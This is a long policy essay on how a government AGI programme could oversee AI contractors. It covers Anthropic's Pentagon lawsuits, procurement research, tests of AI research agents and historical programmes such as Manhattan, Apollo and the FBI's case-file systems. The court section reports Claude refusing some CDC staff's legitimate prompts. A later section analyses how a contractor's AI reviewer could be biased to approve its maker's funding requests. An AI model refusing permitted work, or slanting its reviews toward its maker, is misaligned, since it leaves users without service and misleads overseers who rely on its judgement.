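Anthropic sued under two laws in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

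On 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, so the government didn't have to prove bad intentions. The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and feared that a defence system might fail to respond when needed. It held that the department acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI policy.

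The majority had some evidence that Claude could refuse government work, because staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found that it rejected some of their prompts. They were using the commercial version, according to the California court, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after delivery. The majority considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could supply updates.

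Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to the rehearing.

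The Pentagon had a reasonable concern. A military that relies on a model needs to know whether it will work in an emergency, and elected leaders have a better claim than a company to decide how the armed forces fight. Michael testified that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. If his account is right, few commanders would accept that arrangement. Even Judge Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

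The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic but instead invoked a rarely used supply-chain law, as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed. It had taken 18 months to clear the company, but it went from the announcement to the formal exclusion in four days. In the California case, the department conceded that it had made procedural errors. The exclusion also affected agencies that had no part in the dispute. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

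The government soon wanted to use some of that technology again. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. These actions are hard to reconcile with a technical judgement that Anthropic was too dangerous to use as a supplier.

The damage such an exclusion does to an AGI programme depends on which company the programme loses. If the quality of companies follows a bell curve, the best of five is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above average. If politicians exclude one of the five at random, the best of the remaining four is expected to be 1.03 above. If they exclude the best company, the next best is expected to be only 0.50 above.

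Courts may act too late to offer much protection. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, and quotes the judges' reluctance to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Officials could describe almost any decision in an AGI programme as urgent and vital to national security.

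Other suppliers saw Anthropic lose its government business within weeks of telling the Pentagon that its model was not reliable enough for a use the department wanted to keep open. A company that depends on a single government customer might keep such doubts to itself, leaving officials to discover the model's weaknesses on their own.

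## Knowing enough to judge contractors

An agency that contracts out its research still has to understand the model its supplier builds. Officials will find weaknesses that the supplier doesn't disclose only if they know what to look for.

Economists treat buying from a better-informed supplier as a principal-agent problem. The principal (the agency) pays an agent (the company) that knows more about its own effort and the quality of the result. The agency wants the best model for its money, while the company also wants profit and further contracts. A fixed price gives the company a reason to save money, including by cutting corners where the agency can't see. Reimbursing the company's costs removes much of that temptation, but also the reason to economise. The better the agency can judge the work, the less the choice between these contracts matters.

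### A training run that failed

Suppose a company has spent $400 million of public money on a training run, roughly what GPT-4.5 cost, and the model falls short of the agreed target. The company says its method is sound but it had too little compute, and asks for another $400 million. It may be right, but bad data, a design flaw like Behemoth's or an undiscovered bug can also produce a weak model. A company that made such a mistake has a strong reason to blame the budget, and may even believe its own explanation.

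Some evidence would help reviewers judge whether a model missed its target because it had too little compute or because something else went wrong. Before a large run, developers usually train small models to forecast how prediction error will fall. If the large model's error followed that forecast to the end, the company may just have needed more compute. If the error departed from the forecast partway, there was probably another problem, which a bigger run could repeat. Matching the forecast isn't conclusive, because a model can predict text as well as expected and still reason badly across a long document. Reviewers can also check how much of the paid chip time went on restarts, or train pairs of small models that differ only in the suspected part.

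The agency can do little of this unless the contract gives it the logs, saved copies of the model and some compute of its own. Before they sign, officials therefore have to know what they will want to inspect.

To estimate what a good reviewer could be worth, suppose that half of such failures come from a lack of compute, that a second $400 million run is wasted in the other half, and that the company gives the same explanation either way. Officials then learn nothing from its report, and if they always pay, they waste an average of $200 million per request. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, would approve a bad request in only 10% of all cases, which cuts the average waste to $40 million, but would also refuse a deserving request in another 10%. Even so, a team of 20 experts paid $2 million a year each could earn back its cost on the first request.

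### What a smart buyer has to know

Donald Kettl, who studies public administration, argued in *Sharing Power* (1993) that a government relying on private companies must be a smart buyer. It must know what to buy, whom to buy it from and what it has bought. He found that the Environmental Protection Agency depended so heavily on contractors in the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste that it struggled to supervise them. He also argued that competition does little to protect the government when there are few sellers, or when the government is the only customer and no market price exists. A secret AGI programme would have both problems.

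An agency can hire a second company to check the first, but it then has to judge the second company's work. Only a handful of firms work at the frontier, so the checker would probably compete with the first company or hope to work for it later.

A more detailed contract helps only up to a point. It can specify the number of chips, the delivery date and the scores a model must reach, but not how carefully engineers should investigate a strange reading. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves out something important because nobody can describe it in advance or prove it in court.

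*The Proper Scope of Government* (Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1997) compares the incentives of private contractors and public managers. In the model, whoever runs a service can look for ways to improve quality and ways to cut costs, though the cost cuts also damage quality. A private contractor can cut costs without permission and keep all the savings, but it has to negotiate with the government to be paid for an improvement, and gets about half of the gain. A public manager needs approval for both, and gets a smaller share because the government could carry out part of the idea without that manager.

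For example, skipping tests on long texts might save a contractor $10 million but lower the model's value by $30 million. If the contract doesn't mention those tests, the contractor gains by skipping them. A public manager doesn't gain, because the government would refuse permission to skip them. Suppose instead that a better training method would add $30 million of value but take effort worth $10 million to develop. The contractor expects to get half the gain, $15 million, and develops it. A public manager who can claim only a quarter of the gain expects $7.5 million and doesn't develop it.

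Hart, Shleifer and Vishny concluded that public provision is best where hidden cost-cutting does serious damage and innovation matters little. They put the police and armed forces in this group, but favoured private companies for refuse collection and weapons production. Frontier research is hard to classify because hidden cost-cutting could be dangerous and innovation is the purpose. Their reasoning favours contracting out the search for new methods while public staff run fixed tests of the results. But their model leaves out curiosity and professional pride, which might lead public researchers to develop better methods anyway.

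The economist Oliver Williamson studied what happens after a contract is signed. Several companies may compete for the work at first, but the winner gains knowledge and builds equipment that no competitor has. If only the contractor understands the training code, replacing the contractor could mean starting again. The contractor knows this and can use it to demand more money, say another $400 million.

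In a 1999 essay on public and private bureaucracies, Williamson argued that public agencies suit tasks such as foreign policy, where loyalty and honesty matter more than low cost, because their staff have secure jobs and little to gain financially from bending the truth. He still saw them as a last resort. Working out why a training run failed is more like these tasks than training the model is, because someone whose bonus depends on a second run is badly placed to judge whether it should happen.

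### How much good buyers save

It is hard to measure how much officials' skill matters, because an agency that seems capable may just have easier things to buy. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) addresses this problem with data from Russia, where procurement officials often change employers or buy for several organisations at once. It compares what organisations such as schools and hospitals paid for the same goods when they worked with different officials. The data cover 16 million purchases from 2011 to 2016, with goods sorted into narrow categories by the wording of the contracts.

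The officials and organisations doing the buying accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, split about evenly between the two. If the worst quarter of buyers had performed as well as buyers at the 75th percentile, the government would have spent about 12% less, saving $10 billion a year. Buyers who paid less also tended to have fewer problems, such as delays and overruns, and attracted more bidders. An AGI programme may not be able to attract more bidders if only three or four companies can do the work.

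Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) studied US federal purchases of services and construction work. To isolate the effect of an office's competence, they used the deaths of certain kinds of employees, which change competence for reasons unrelated to the office's contracts. More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations, and cooperation within the office seemed to be a major reason.

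*Bureaucratic competence and procurement outcomes* (Decarolis and Iossa, 2018), an earlier version of the work, estimates that if every federal office had been as competent as NASA's, which were in the top 10%, delays between 2010 and 2015 would have fallen by 7.2 million days in total and price renegotiations by $13.5 billion. This projects the effects of employees' deaths onto the whole government, so the totals are less certain than the direction of the effect. A death can also disrupt an office in ways unrelated to competence, which would make competence look more important than it is.

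### When rules help and when they get in the way

Contracts performed better when American officials had more discretion over small purchases, even though strict rules might limit the damage that the worst buyers do. Agencies can make these purchases under a simplified procedure that gives officials wide discretion, and in fiscal 2011 the government raised its limit from $100,000 to $150,000. *Rules versus discretion in public procurement* (Carril, 2021) compared contracts from the five years before that year with contracts from the five years after it. Contracts in the range newly covered by the procedure had 32% smaller cost overruns and 7% shorter delays.

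The higher limit also led agencies to sign about 4,000 extra contracts a year. Because this meant comparing different sets of purchases, Carril warned that the improvement is not purely an effect of lighter rules, although it hardly changed when he controlled for the product and the buying office. Using a model of the same data, he estimated that officials acting in the government's interest handled over 82% of purchases, and that the full rules cost an average of $12,800 per contract to comply with. That cost matters for a $120,000 purchase but is trivial for a billion-dollar cluster, where discretion would have to be justified by better choices.

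Some legal experts distrust this kind of freedom. Reforms in the 1990s gave American officials more of it. VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research, reports a claim that accountability and performance have fallen since then.

The strongest test of discretion is an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat worked with the provincial government and 600 procurement officers across 26 districts. The officers bought ordinary supplies such as stationery. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive more freedom from the auditors who approved purchases in advance, bonuses for good value, both, or neither.

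Giving officers freedom but no bonuses lowered prices by 9% without lowering quality. It helped most where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall and worked only where the auditor did not cause delays. Bandiera and her colleagues concluded in *Autonomy*, their VoxDev summary of the experiment, that requiring approval in advance probably does more harm than good in many places. They preferred to give officers freedom and audit their purchases rigorously afterwards.

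In the widest comparison, *Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (2022), Bosio, Djankov and colleagues asked more than 1,200 lawyers, builders and officials in 187 countries about the same imaginary job, resurfacing 20 kilometres of road for $2.5 million. Stricter procurement laws were associated with better results in countries with low public-sector capacity and worse results in countries with high capacity. Bosio and colleagues explain this using the example of a rule that makes officials accept the lowest bid. The rule stops a corrupt official from excluding an honest company in exchange for a bribe, but it also stops a capable official from excluding a company that does bad work. This is a correlation, and countries with strict laws may differ in other ways that affect their roads.

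The studies mostly support the view that rules protect weak agencies and hinder capable ones. Best and colleagues found a similar pattern in Russia with a rule favouring domestic goods. Prices fell by 12% when the least effective quarter of buyers applied the rule, but by only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did.

The Punjab experiment fits less neatly, because giving purchasing officers more freedom worked well in a state that few would call highly capable. Punjab's rules gave auditors power over purchases, and some auditors made purchasing worse than it was when officers were left alone. So before an agency adds a rule, it should ask whether the people enforcing it will do better than the people it restrains.

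A new AI agency might also be weak because its officials, though honest, don't understand what they are buying. The weak agencies in Bosio and colleagues' model are weak because they are corrupt. Rules help an agency without expertise only where somebody can check compliance without expert knowledge, as when it pays only for chips that pass a test. Officials can't use a rule to work out why a training run failed. A ban on paying for second attempts would limit the losses, but on the assumption used earlier it would also end a sound project half the time.

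### From road repairs to research

These studies mostly leave out research. Best and colleagues excluded even services and public works, because these vary too much for their prices to be compared, and Carril excluded research contracts because special rules apply to them. Yet contracts pay for roughly a third of federally funded research in the United States, according to ITIF (2021), a technology-policy think tank, and the officers who award them have a lot of discretion.

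The closest evidence comes from American military research contracts. Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues (2021), in *Buyers' role in innovation procurement*, again used the deaths of federal employees. A 1% increase in the share of relevant officers who died reduced patents per contract by 32.3% and citations to those patents by 20.5%. Deaths in the six months before the award accounted for these effects. They take this as a sign that designing a contract and choosing the winner matter more than monitoring the work. This fits the failed training run, where officials can examine the logs only if the contract gives them that right.

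Patents are a poor measure of AI research because companies keep much of it secret. The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small change in staff, so its direction is more credible than its exact size.

Even skilled officials may not be able to pick the best research direction reliably, because specialists often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees judge the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Explaining a failed run is still much harder than comparing stationery prices, but it should be easier than choosing a research direction, because the run leaves records and reviewers can test possible causes on small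 models.

### AI as an adviser

An agency without enough experts could ask an AI model to examine the contractor's claim. Kirgis and colleagues tested related skills by giving AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra money for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' two papers as conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

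The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and completed large literature reviews without human help, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. One agent also noticed a statistical error that had briefly seemed to reverse its main finding. An agency could plausibly use such agents to read a contractor's logs, redraw its error curve and train the small comparison models, so that a few experts could check much more work.

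The agents were much worse at interpreting the results. After a few methods of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings failed, one agent concluded that no such method would help. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". An adviser with the same habit could easily dismiss a contractor's method after two weak experiments. Both agents also settled on an approach too early and spent less than half their model budget.

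The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, including hand-picked data. But the reviewers listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. An official who has to judge other people's work without knowing the field might also struggle to tell which of 30 possible reasons for a failed run matter most.

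The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The human experts rejected the papers too, but with no good paper to review, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewer recognised quality or rejected everything.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan further experiments with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better. An agency should still test each new model on the job it would do. It could plant known faults in small training runs, leave others sound, and count how often the model misses a fault or reports one that isn't there.

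The most capable adviser may be an AI model made by the company under review. That model is a poor source of a second opinion on, for example, the company's request for another $400 million. It may have been trained on the same engineers' code and documents, and so miss the problems they missed. The company could also have trained it, deliberately or not, to favour the company's methods.

Even a partial bias would let many more bad requests through. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier calculation still approves 80% of sound requests but now approves 60% of bad ones, up from 20%. The share of approved requests that are bad would rise from 20% to 43%. Officials would find the bias hard to notice, because the model would still reject some of its maker's requests.

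A competitor's model might be biased the other way. An agency could use models from several companies, remove the contractor's name from the records and run at least one openly published model on its own machines. It could also forbid suppliers to update the models during a review. These precautions would help, but models trained on much the same public text may make the same mistakes, and a model might recognise its maker's code even without the name.

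Officials also need a way to check suppliers' claims about the models themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which documents the model's testing, did not mention this work. The claim may well be true, but an official relying on it would need the records of that training and someone able to read them.

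## Large government technology programmes that succeeded and failed

Officials running a large technology programme have to pick a method, find the people, write the contracts and judge the results, and failing badly at one of these can waste everything they did well. Supporters of a state AGI programme usually point to the Manhattan Project, the Apollo Moon landings or Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines. Critics can point to expensive software that governments ordered and never used.

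### The Manhattan Project, decision by decision

Work on the atomic bomb was delayed partly because the uranium committee took months to give Fermi $6,000. It was also delayed because Vannevar Bush, the engineer who led the US government's wartime research, got no clear answer from his expert panels until a British report showed him what to ask. According to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, two panels reported to Bush in the spring and summer of 1941. They supported more work on uranium but promised no weapon soon. The British report then set out a concrete plan: ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and it could be ready in about two years. Bush then set up a third panel to answer specific questions, such as how much uranium a bomb needed and how destructive it would be, and in November it broadly confirmed the British result.

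By spring 1942, the US atomic bomb programme had plenty of money but little time. It had four possible methods of producing material for a bomb. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, by forcing a gas through porous barriers, spinning it in a centrifuge or using magnets, as in the calutrons later built at Oak Ridge. The fourth made plutonium in a nuclear reactor. The scientists in charge couldn't tell which would work first, so in May they recommended taking all four towards full production.

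The Army took over construction that summer, but its first commander put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. In September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to buy the site and secured a higher priority for materials. In October he found the Chicago physicists still debating reactor designs and gave them a week to decide. He told them that a wrong decision was better than none, and that they should pursue several designs if no single one stood out. Groves was not a physicist, so he left the choice of design to them, and White House backing meant he could pay for whatever they chose.

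In November the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and went straight to full-size plants for the other three methods, skipping pilot plants. This haste caused problems at two of the plants. At Y-12, the calutron plant, rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets, and Groves had to shut down the first unit in December 1943. They also built the huge gas-barrier plant before anyone could make a good enough barrier for it.

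Some of the help came from separating uranium in tall columns with one hot wall and one cold wall, a method the uranium committee had briefly considered and rejected in 1940. The physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, told Groves about this work, and Groves soon ordered a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's. By early 1945 Oak Ridge was running three uranium processes, with the output of one feeding another. Wentworth complained that a single funder had left the alternatives in fusion short of money. The Manhattan Project avoided that problem here because another part of government, the Navy, had kept funding the rejected method.

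Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont for the plutonium plants. Its managers thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely, yet they took the job for their costs plus one dollar. They also offered the government all patents and promised to stay out of the bomb business after the war, because critics had accused the company of profiteering in the First World War. Crawford Greenewalt, who coordinated DuPont's work with the physicists, gave up the company's reactor design in February 1943 after concluding that the physicists' design was better.

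DuPont also built the reactor with many more uranium tubes than the design needed, which some scientists thought was overcautious. When the first large reactor started up at Hanford, in Washington State, in September 1944, its power soon fell until the reaction stopped. Xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. The spare tubes let DuPont add enough uranium to overcome the effect. A buyer might have refused to pay for the extra tubes if they suspected the contractor of inflating the design for profit, but DuPont's one-dollar fee gave Groves little reason to suspect this.

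The largest change of course came on 17 July 1944, when Los Alamos gave up its plan to set off the plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another, the method it used for uranium. Tests had shown that plutonium from a reactor contained an impurity that would start the reaction too early. The laboratory already had an alternative, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had worked on it at low priority until the mathematician John von Neumann persuaded Oppenheimer of its promise in late 1943. Oppenheimer now reorganised the laboratory around implosion, and the bomb worked in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

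By an auditor's usual measures, the Manhattan Project went badly. Bush's report of December 1942 itemised $500 million of spending, and Groves had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. The scientists had feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready. Gosling argues that secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. If the programme had been public, spending so much on a plutonium gun that could not work would have led to hearings.

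### How NASA chose a route to the Moon

In May 1961 President Kennedy set Apollo's goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. About 400,000 people worked on the programme at its peak in the mid-1960s, roughly nine in ten of them for companies and universities. But NASA could check the contractors' work because it had engineers who had built rockets themselves. Many came from Wernher von Braun's team, which NASA took over from the Army in 1960. They built the first stages of the early Saturn rockets in their own workshops before handing production to industry.

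NASA had three possible flight plans for landing astronauts on the Moon. In the first, one very large rocket would carry a spacecraft directly to the Moon's surface and back. In the second, smaller rockets would launch parts for astronauts to join in Earth orbit. In the third, the main spacecraft would stay in orbit around the Moon while a light lander went down to the surface and back. The third plan saved a lot of weight because the fuel and heat shield for the journey home never had to land. Most NASA engineers disliked it at first, since two astronauts would have no way home if the lander failed to meet the main spacecraft.

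John Houbolt, an engineer at one of NASA's research centres, thought they were wrong. In November 1961 he bypassed several superiors and wrote to Robert Seamans, one of the agency's top officials, who had the idea studied properly. Von Braun accepted it in June 1962, although his own centre would have had more work under the Earth-orbit plan, and NASA announced its choice in July. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, continued to oppose it, even in front of the president, but Kennedy left the decision with NASA. Settling the question took more than a year, compared with a week for Groves. But NASA chose the best of its ideas, because its senior engineers could follow an argument from outside their own group and repeat the calculations.

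NASA paid Apollo's main contractors on a cost-plus basis and later added incentives. Apollo cost about $25 billion, compared with the roughly $20 billion that NASA's head, James Webb, had told Congress to expect. According to histories of Apollo, Webb had first raised his engineers' estimate considerably, so the modest overrun partly reflects a cautious budget. NASA's expert staff did not prevent every failure. In late 1965 the programme's director reviewed the company that built the spacecraft and found serious faults in its management and workmanship. Just over a year later, a cabin fire in one of the company's spacecraft killed three astronauts during a ground test.

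### Six vaccines at once

Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. If each vaccine had a 40% chance of success, six independent attempts would give a 95% chance that at least one worked. That chance would fall to 78% if the two vaccines in each pair always succeeded or failed together, and to 40% if all six used a single technology and succeeded or failed together. The programme's chief scientist, Moncef Slaoui, had run vaccine research at the drug company GSK, so the government had someone who could make these choices. He worked as a contractor, which let him keep GSK shares that an official might have had to sell.

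The government also removed much of the companies' financial risk. It paid for factories and doses during trials so that any successful vaccine would be available at once, accepting that it would lose public money on any that failed. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if the regulator authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it.

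Of the six COVID-19 vaccines that Operation Warp Speed backed, two won US authorisation in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in July 2022. The other two never did. The programme aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but GAO reported that companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month. It was still an extraordinary success. But its buyers had an advantage that an AGI programme would lack. They didn't have to trust the companies' own judgement, because large placebo-controlled trials showed which vaccines worked, according to a standard that the regulator had published beforehand.

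### The FBI's case files

The FBI wanted something much simpler, a searchable electronic record of its investigations. In June 2001 it hired the contractor SAIC to give its old case software a web interface, as part of a wider modernisation programme called Trilogy. After the attacks of 11 September, the FBI decided that agents needed an entirely new system, the Virtual Case File, and needed it sooner. SAIC had been under contract for a year by the time agents and contractors had worked out what this system should do.

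SAIC delivered a first version in December 2003. The FBI rejected it and listed 17 problems, which took until March 2004 to fix (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization*, 2005). Security and record-keeping still needed a lot of work. A year later the FBI abandoned the system, after spending about $170 million on it. Congress had also given Trilogy $78 million to speed it up, but the new computers and network arrived about 22 months after the accelerated deadline and only slightly before the original one.

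The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General blamed the problems of the FBI's Trilogy programme on shifting requirements, weak contracts and poor oversight, among other causes. The FBI had five permanent or acting chief information officers and ten Trilogy project managers in about three years. An arbitrator later attributed 19 of 59 defects to the FBI's changes of requirements and the other 40 to errors by the supplier, SAIC.

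The FBI had received warnings about its computer projects. *Audit Critical of FBI's IT Management* (Mark, 2002) reported the Department of Justice Inspector General's finding that the bureau was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on such projects without adequate assurance that they would meet their goals. Before the audit that described the Virtual Case File's failure, the Inspector General's office also told Congress that it doubted the project's schedule.

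The FBI then ordered a replacement, Sentinel. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Sentinel Audit III* (2007), Lockheed Martin was to build it in four phases for $305 million, and the FBI's project management office would cost another $120 million. The Niskanen Center's *Sentinel or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk* lists at least 18 boards, committees and offices that oversaw Sentinel or its predecessor. Yet by August 2010 the FBI had spent about $405 million of a $451 million budget and had received only two of the four phases, according to Nextgov's *Inspector general slams FBI IT program; bureau officials defend it* (2010).

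The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported that the FBI had stopped Lockheed's work that July and announced in September that it would direct the rest itself. The FBI cut the team from hundreds of people to a few dozen in one building and adopted Agile development, in which a small group produces working software every few weeks and revises its plan each time. The new team could build the most useful functions first and correct mistakes without negotiating a contract change. According to an outside review described in Route Fifty's *Report cites FBI's 'weaknesses' on Agile development* (2011), the FBI had only half adopted the method, because it had fixed both the deadline and the list of functions and hadn't involved users enough.

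Few outsiders expected the FBI's plan for finishing Sentinel to work. MITRE, a non-profit centre that advises the government, estimated that the remaining work would cost $351 million. The FBI estimated $20 million, and the Inspector General had "significant concerns" about its plan, according to The Washington Times (2010). Sentinel went into use in July 2012, ten months after the FBI's new deadline, at a total cost of about $441 million. If we subtract what the FBI had spent by August 2010, the last two phases cost about $36 million, about a tenth of MITRE's estimate.

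That comparison is too favourable to the FBI. The small team saved money partly by working better and partly because the FBI let it deliver less. InformationWeek's *FBI Sentinel Case Management System Actually Over Budget* reports that the finished system lacked many features of the original plan, and that the original estimate had included two years of running costs. By 2014, running costs and new functions had raised the budget to $551.4 million, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General.

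### HealthCare.gov, air traffic control and patient records

HealthCare.gov, the site where many Americans buy health insurance, failed on its first day, 1 October 2013, when only six people enrolled. The federal health-insurance agency had divided the work among about 60 contracts without putting anyone clearly in charge of making the parts work together. The Government Accountability Office found that the agency had started before it knew what it needed, and that the main cost-plus contract grew from $56 million to over $209 million. The health department's inspector general later counted 18 written warnings in the two years before the launch.

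The White House brought in a small group of engineers, several of them from Silicon Valley, to repair HealthCare.gov. They first installed software that showed which parts of the site were slow, which nobody had been able to see before. Mikey Dickerson, who had helped keep Google's services running, held daily meetings at which the person who knew most about a problem spoke, whatever their rank. The president's aides backed the group, so it could set priorities for contractors who had previously been responsible only for their own parts of the site. By early December pages loaded in under a second instead of eight, and 50,000 people could use the site at once. The group's task was easier than the original builders' in one respect, because the faults were now visible and everyone agreed on what counted as fixed.

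The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned its Advanced Automation System in the early 1980s to replace the computers and screens of American air traffic controllers. IBM won the contract in 1988 after a long design competition. The FAA wanted the most important functions to be down for no more than about three seconds a year, and it kept changing the requirements as controllers tried out the screens. The estimated cost rose from $2.5 billion to about $7 billion before the agency cancelled or cut back most of the work in 1994. GAO, which had warned about the plan since the 1980s, later concluded that $1.5 billion of the $2.6 billion spent had been wasted.

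Many people blamed the Federal Aviation Administration's problems on procurement and personnel rules, and Congress exempted the agency from most of those rules in 1996. Two decades later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the exemptions had not brought the expected improvements in cost and efficiency.

England's National Programme for IT tried to give every National Health Service patient an electronic record. Starting in 2002, ministers divided the country into five regions and gave each to a single supplier under ten-year contracts that paid on delivery. Officials awarded these contracts in about a year, which was very fast for deals worth some £6 billion in total. Hospitals had little say in the systems they were supposed to use. One supplier, Accenture, left in 2006, and the contract with another, Fujitsu, ended in 2008 in a dispute that lasted for years.

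In April 2006, 23 computer scientists publicly asked Parliament to arrange an independent technical review, but the programme carried on without one. In 2011 the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found that the £2.7 billion spent on patient record systems had not been good value, and the government announced that it would dismantle the programme. Some simpler parts, including digital X-rays, worked. Because the government paid suppliers on delivery, taxpayers did not pay in full for systems that never arrived, but the programme still set hospitals back by most of a decade.

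### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Goal | Technical choices | Staff | Contracts | Parallel attempts | Authority to spend | Cost | Time and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A working bomb | Scientists and DuPont, to Groves's deadlines | Universities, companies, the Army | Mostly cost-plus | Several routes to material, two bomb types | Groves, with White House backing | About $2.2bn; $500m itemised in 1942 | Under three years from full approval; succeeded |
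| Apollo | A landing by 1970 | NASA engineers | NASA centres and contractors | Cost-plus, later with incentives | Three flight plans studied, one built | NASA, with yearly votes in Congress | About $25bn; $20bn expected | Eight years; succeeded |
| Warp Speed | A vaccine that passed trials | Companies; officials chose the six | Drug companies, health and Army officials | Development deals and advance purchases | Six vaccines | Emergency funds | About $18bn by the end of 2020; $10bn at first | Seven months to the first authorisation; succeeded |
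| Virtual Case File | Changed after signing | SAIC and FBI managers | Mainly one contractor | Cost-plus | None | FBI, with money from Congress | $170m; $119m planned | Nearly four years; abandoned |
| Sentinel | Clear, later narrower | Lockheed, then the FBI | Contractor, then a small mixed team | Cost-plus, then under FBI direction | None | FBI, within a capped budget | $441m; $425m planned, for more | Six years instead of under four; in use |
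| HealthCare.gov | Fixed date, late requirements | Split among contractors, then the rescue team | Contractors, then recruits from industry | Mostly cost-plus | None | Health agency | Main contract $209m; $56m at first | Failed at launch; usable two months later |
| Advanced Automation System | Kept changing | FAA and IBM | FAA and IBM | Design competition, then one supplier | Two designs, then one | FAA, with yearly votes in Congress | $2.6bn spent; estimate rose to about $7bn | Over ten years; mostly cancelled |
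| National Programme for IT | A record for every patient | Central office and suppliers | Large companies | Payment on delivery | None within a region | Central health budget | £6.4bn spent by 2011; about £12bn forecast | Nine years; dismantled |

The successful programmes had stable goals and people in charge who could follow the technical arguments. They also compared several methods before depending on one, although Apollo did so only on paper. Overspending does not distinguish the successes from the failures. The Manhattan Project cost more than four times what Bush had itemised, while the FBI's Virtual Case File cost 1.4 times its budget and produced nothing usable. Urgency and extra money don't distinguish them either, because the FBI had both. The table has eight programmes and almost as many features that might explain their results, so other explanations fit it nearly as well.

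Every failure in the table had early warnings, but so did some successes, so warnings predict failure less reliably than the table suggests. DuPont's managers gave plutonium production low odds, and MITRE was far too pessimistic about Sentinel. People are more likely to forget such doubts when the project succeeds.

### How often IT projects overrun

A better way to estimate a new project's risk is to look at a reference class, which is a large set of comparable projects that weren't chosen for their results. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from American federal agencies and half from companies. They had estimated and final costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the average cost was 1.8 times the estimate because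 a minority of projects went far over.

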